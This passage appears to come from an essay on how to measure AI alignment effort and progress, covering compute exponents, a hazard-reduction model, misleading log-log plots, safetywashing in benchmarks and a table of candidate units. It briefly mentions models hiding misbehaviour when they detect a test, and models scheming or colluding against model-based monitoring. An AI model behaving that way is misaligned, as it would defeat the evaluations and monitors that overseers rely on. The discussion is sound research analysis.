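and even unlimited compute would raise the index only to 3.6. At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out of its main model, partly for simplicity, and treats experimental compute as the only input.

### Would alignment have the same exponents?

Nobody has published exponents for alignment. Estimating them would require a measure of how much alignment progress each combination of inputs produced, and people are looking for a unit because no such measure exists.

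Company spending offers a rough way around this. If research follows Greenblatt's formula and a company divides its money sensibly, its spending on each input should be proportional to that input's exponent. If we subtract the final training runs of Z.ai and MiniMax from their research compute and count their whole payrolls as research staff, compute accounts for about 70% of the combined spending at each company, compared with the 45% that Greenblatt's main exponents imply. This could mean that the exponent on compute is nearer 0.7. It could also mean that extra staff add less than proportionally to labour in Greenblatt's sense, so companies stop hiring sooner. We can't tell from this check which explanation is right. If a company published the salaries and compute of its safety teams, we could do the same calculation for alignment.

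A cheaper way to estimate the exponent would be to survey alignment researchers about how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. With an exponent of 0.45, that cut would slow progress to 35% of its former rate. If the researchers expected to go on at half speed, the exponent would be 0.3. If they expected to lose only a fifth of their speed, it would be about 0.1.

The answers would probably differ a lot within the field. Reading transcripts takes hardly any compute, while training a model to be deceptive and then trying to fix it takes a lot. Anthropic's observation that safety research usually takes less compute than training frontier models suggests a lower exponent than for capability, but the complaints of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggest that the exponent isn't close to zero. AI agents complicate any estimate because their cost is counted as compute, although much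 of what they do is labour.

### Safety knowledge as lower risk

Gan's final unit measures safety knowledge by how much risk it removes, not by the number of people or chips. In this model, the hazard is the probability per month that humans permanently lose control over AI, given that they haven't already. A stock of knowledge S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Adding log 2, or about 0.69, to the stock halves the hazard in every later month.

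Knowledge accumulates at a rate that depends on s, the share of compute a company gives to safety research:

monthly gain in S = 0.0861 × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

At a share of 5%, y equals 1. At 10% it is

½ + ½ × √2 = 0.5 + 0.707 = 1.207

so doubling the share speeds up learning by about a fifth. The first half of y stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by studying models already in use. The second half rises with the square root of the share, so it grows by 41%, which is about 21% of the total.

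| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning | Hazard left after a year of learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 29% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 21% |

The last column compares the hazard with what it would be, at the same level of capability, if nobody had learned anything.

Gan chose the 5% starting share, the square root, and the assumption that half of learning needs no dedicated compute. Different choices would change the result a good deal. With the same square root, doubling the share would speed up learning by 41% if all learning needed dedicated compute, but by only 10% if three-quarters needed none. The monthly rate of 0.0861 comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgment that better precautions could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Treating those precautions as a 12-month pause at the start is also Gan's modelling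 choice. Gan presents the results as implications of the scenario's judgments.

Gan's model also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount. If a company's compute quadruples while safety's share stays at 5%, safety knowledge grows no faster. In Greenblatt's formula, four times the compute with the same labour would raise the rate of progress by 87%. Someone who accepts Gan's model should therefore plot shares, and someone who accepts Greenblatt's formula should plot totals.

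### A trial plot

Suppose we plot technical safety researchers against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, so that each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Headcount doubles every three years, close to McAleese's estimates of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Let training compute grow fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range. After t years,

log₂(headcount) = t/3 + a constant

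log₂(compute) = 2t + a constant

Eliminating t gives

log₂(headcount) = (1/6) × log₂(compute) + a constant

The plot is a straight line with a slope of 1/6. Someone could read it as a law that multiplying compute by 64 doubles the number of safety researchers.

But the slope is one growth rate divided by the other. Any two quantities that grow at steady percentage rates make a straight line when plotted this way. The balance of a savings account paying 5% interest would make a straight line against training compute, with a slope of about 1/28. Steady growth is common in this field. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found roughly constant exponential growth in many measures of AI progress, including patents, publications and an index they built from machine learning benchmarks. All of these would make roughly straight lines when plotted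 against training compute or one another.

Real series are less regular, but a strong upward trend in two series can still hide the relationship between them. The following example shows an invented field over four years.

| Year | Growth in compute | Growth in researchers | Compute at end of year | Researchers at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 3-fold | 35% | 3 | 135 |
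| 2 | 6-fold | 15% | 18 | 155 |
| 3 | 3-fold | 35% | 54 | 210 |
| 4 | 5-fold | 20% | 270 | 252 |

On logarithmic axes, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.98, but the correlation between their logarithmic growth rates is almost exactly −1. In this field, safety hiring slowed whenever compute growth sped up, perhaps because the same budget paid for both. Comparing growth rates is therefore a better test of whether compute and safety hiring go together than comparing levels. It can't prove a cause either, because investors' enthusiasm for AI might raise both rates in the same year.

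The public headcount data can't support that test. McAleese's two estimates give one growth rate, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. The earlier points on McAleese's graphs don't help much because they assume constant staffing.

Logarithmic axes also make errors look small. If McAleese's lists had covered 80% of researchers in 2022 but only 60% in 2025, the true figures would be 375 and 1,000, and the slope would be 0.24 instead of 0.17. Few readers would notice the difference on a chart where compute spans a factor of ten thousand, but the field would have grown by 167% rather than 100%.

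### Totals, shares and ratios

The same facts can produce a chart that rises, falls or stays flat. The table assumes 300 researchers at the start, a 64-fold rise in training compute over three years, and a constant safety share of 6%.

| Plotted quantity | At the start | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total technical safety researchers | 300 | 600 | +100% |
| Safety's share of research compute | 6% | 6% | None |
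| Safety researchers per unit of training compute | 300 | 9.4 | −97% |

The ratio is the easiest measure to misuse. Plotting researchers per FLOP against FLOPs puts compute on both axes, so the line slopes down unless the number of researchers grows at least as fast as compute. The slope would be −1 if headcount never changed, and it is −5/6 with headcount doubling every three years. For a level line, the 600 researchers of 2025 would have to become more than 600,000 by 2030, and there is no evidence that alignment will need that many.

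Shares have the opposite problem, because they can't go above 100%. A share that started at 6% and doubled every year would reach 96% after four years, so a straight line on logarithmic axes can't continue for long.

It would be better to plot each measure against time in separate panels than to use one chart, with the total above and the share below. Readers could then see that two quantities had both grown, without a fitted line suggesting that one caused the other. A third panel could show training compute.

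### Plotting outcomes instead

Safety scores seem more promising to plot against compute, since they describe the models and not the companies' spending. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They first gave each model a single capability score by combining its results on twelve benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, with weights chosen to make the scores vary as much as possible between models. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models.

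They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. They repeated the comparison with training compute for the 21 models whose FLOPs they could find or estimate.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
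| MT-Bench, in which a model grades conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so these two tests of alignment with human preferences were about as closely related to capability as capability tests are to each other. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher alignment score as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

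It's debatable how much this shows about alignment. Many safety researchers would not have expected a test of how much people like a chatbot's answers to show whether it deceives anyone. Benchmark scores that rise with capability may also reflect a real improvement, if more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes. But because of the correlation, the rise can't be treated as evidence of extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation, which they define as below 40%, doesn't make a benchmark good.

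Their analysis covers models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Later results on particular kinds of safety are mixed, and whether safety scores rise with capability depends on the test and on how the capability was gained. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, a correlation of roughly 0.3. Ren and colleagues' standard would class that as low, although the two calculations may use different methods. Reasoning training made the model s1.1 give far more harmful answers, whereas Olmo 3's reinforcement learning raised its safety score.

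One remedy is to plot only the part of a safety score that capability doesn't predict. An analyst would fit a line through many models' safety and capability scores, then plot how far each model lies above or below it. If models of a certain capability typically score 70 for safety and one scores 78, the analyst would plot 8 for that model. A rise in this difference over several years would be better evidence of alignment progress than a rise in the raw score. The method would require scores on the same tests for dozens of models, and it would still miss misbehaviour that a model suppresses when it detects a test.

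Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, draws the trends without data. In Barak's sketch, capability grows exponentially and may have begun to bend upward. Alignment also improves by several measures, but too slowly to match the higher stakes. Barak considers it good news that alignment has kept improving beyond the point where people can reliably supervise the models, because models can now monitor other models. His argument assumes that models don't scheme or collude much. If they started to, Barak expects even measuring their alignment would become hard.

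The graphs show Barak's intuitions, as the title says, but the point about stakes can be illustrated with numbers. If a model's failure rate halves every year while the number of consequential actions it takes quadruples, the number of failures doubles every year, even though a chart of alignment scores would show steady improvement. Barak also says that the field needs ways to "productively scale up compute" for honesty, monitoring and doing what users intend. If researchers found such a method and measured its returns over several orders of magnitude, alignment would have something like the scaling laws that made training compute useful.

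### The candidates side by side

The table applies the five tests to all the candidates, including the combined index and Gan's measure of risk. Public data on the companies' overall resources are much better than data on safety. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) presents a database of staff counts and compute spending, but it lists no breakdown between safety and other work.

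| Candidate | Can be added up | Same across generations | Publicly observable | Attributable to alignment | Known relation to safety | Best public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Partly, since data sets overlap | No | For open models | Partly | Only from single experiments | Counts in open models' reports |
| Safety fine-tuning FLOPs | Yes | No, they rise with model size | Rarely | Not when training is mixed | No | SK Telecom's token counts |
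| Red-team hours | Yes, ignoring skill | No | Rarely | Mostly misuse | No, though time-to-fault has one | Contest results and a few company estimates |
| Evaluation coverage | No | No | At the leading companies | Partly | Only through random, independent tests | System cards |
| Researcher headcount | Yes, ignoring skill | Not since agents took over much of the work | For small organisations | Partly | No | McAleese's lists |
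| Safety's share of company compute | Only as weighted GPU-hours | Better than most | No | Depends on the company's definition | No | Anthropic's estimate for one week |
| Alignment tax | No, taxes compound | Only at a fixed level of safety | Rarely | Yes, by comparing two models | It measures cost at a given level of safety | Studies of small open models |
| Dollars | Yes | Only at constant prices | As company totals | No | No | Epoch AI's spending breakdown |
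| Labour-and-compute index | Once someone has set the exponents | Only if the exponents hold | No | No better than its inputs | No | None for alignment |
| Reduction in hazard | Yes, on a logarithmic scale | Yes, by definition | No | Mostly | Yes, by definition | None, only Gan's scenario |
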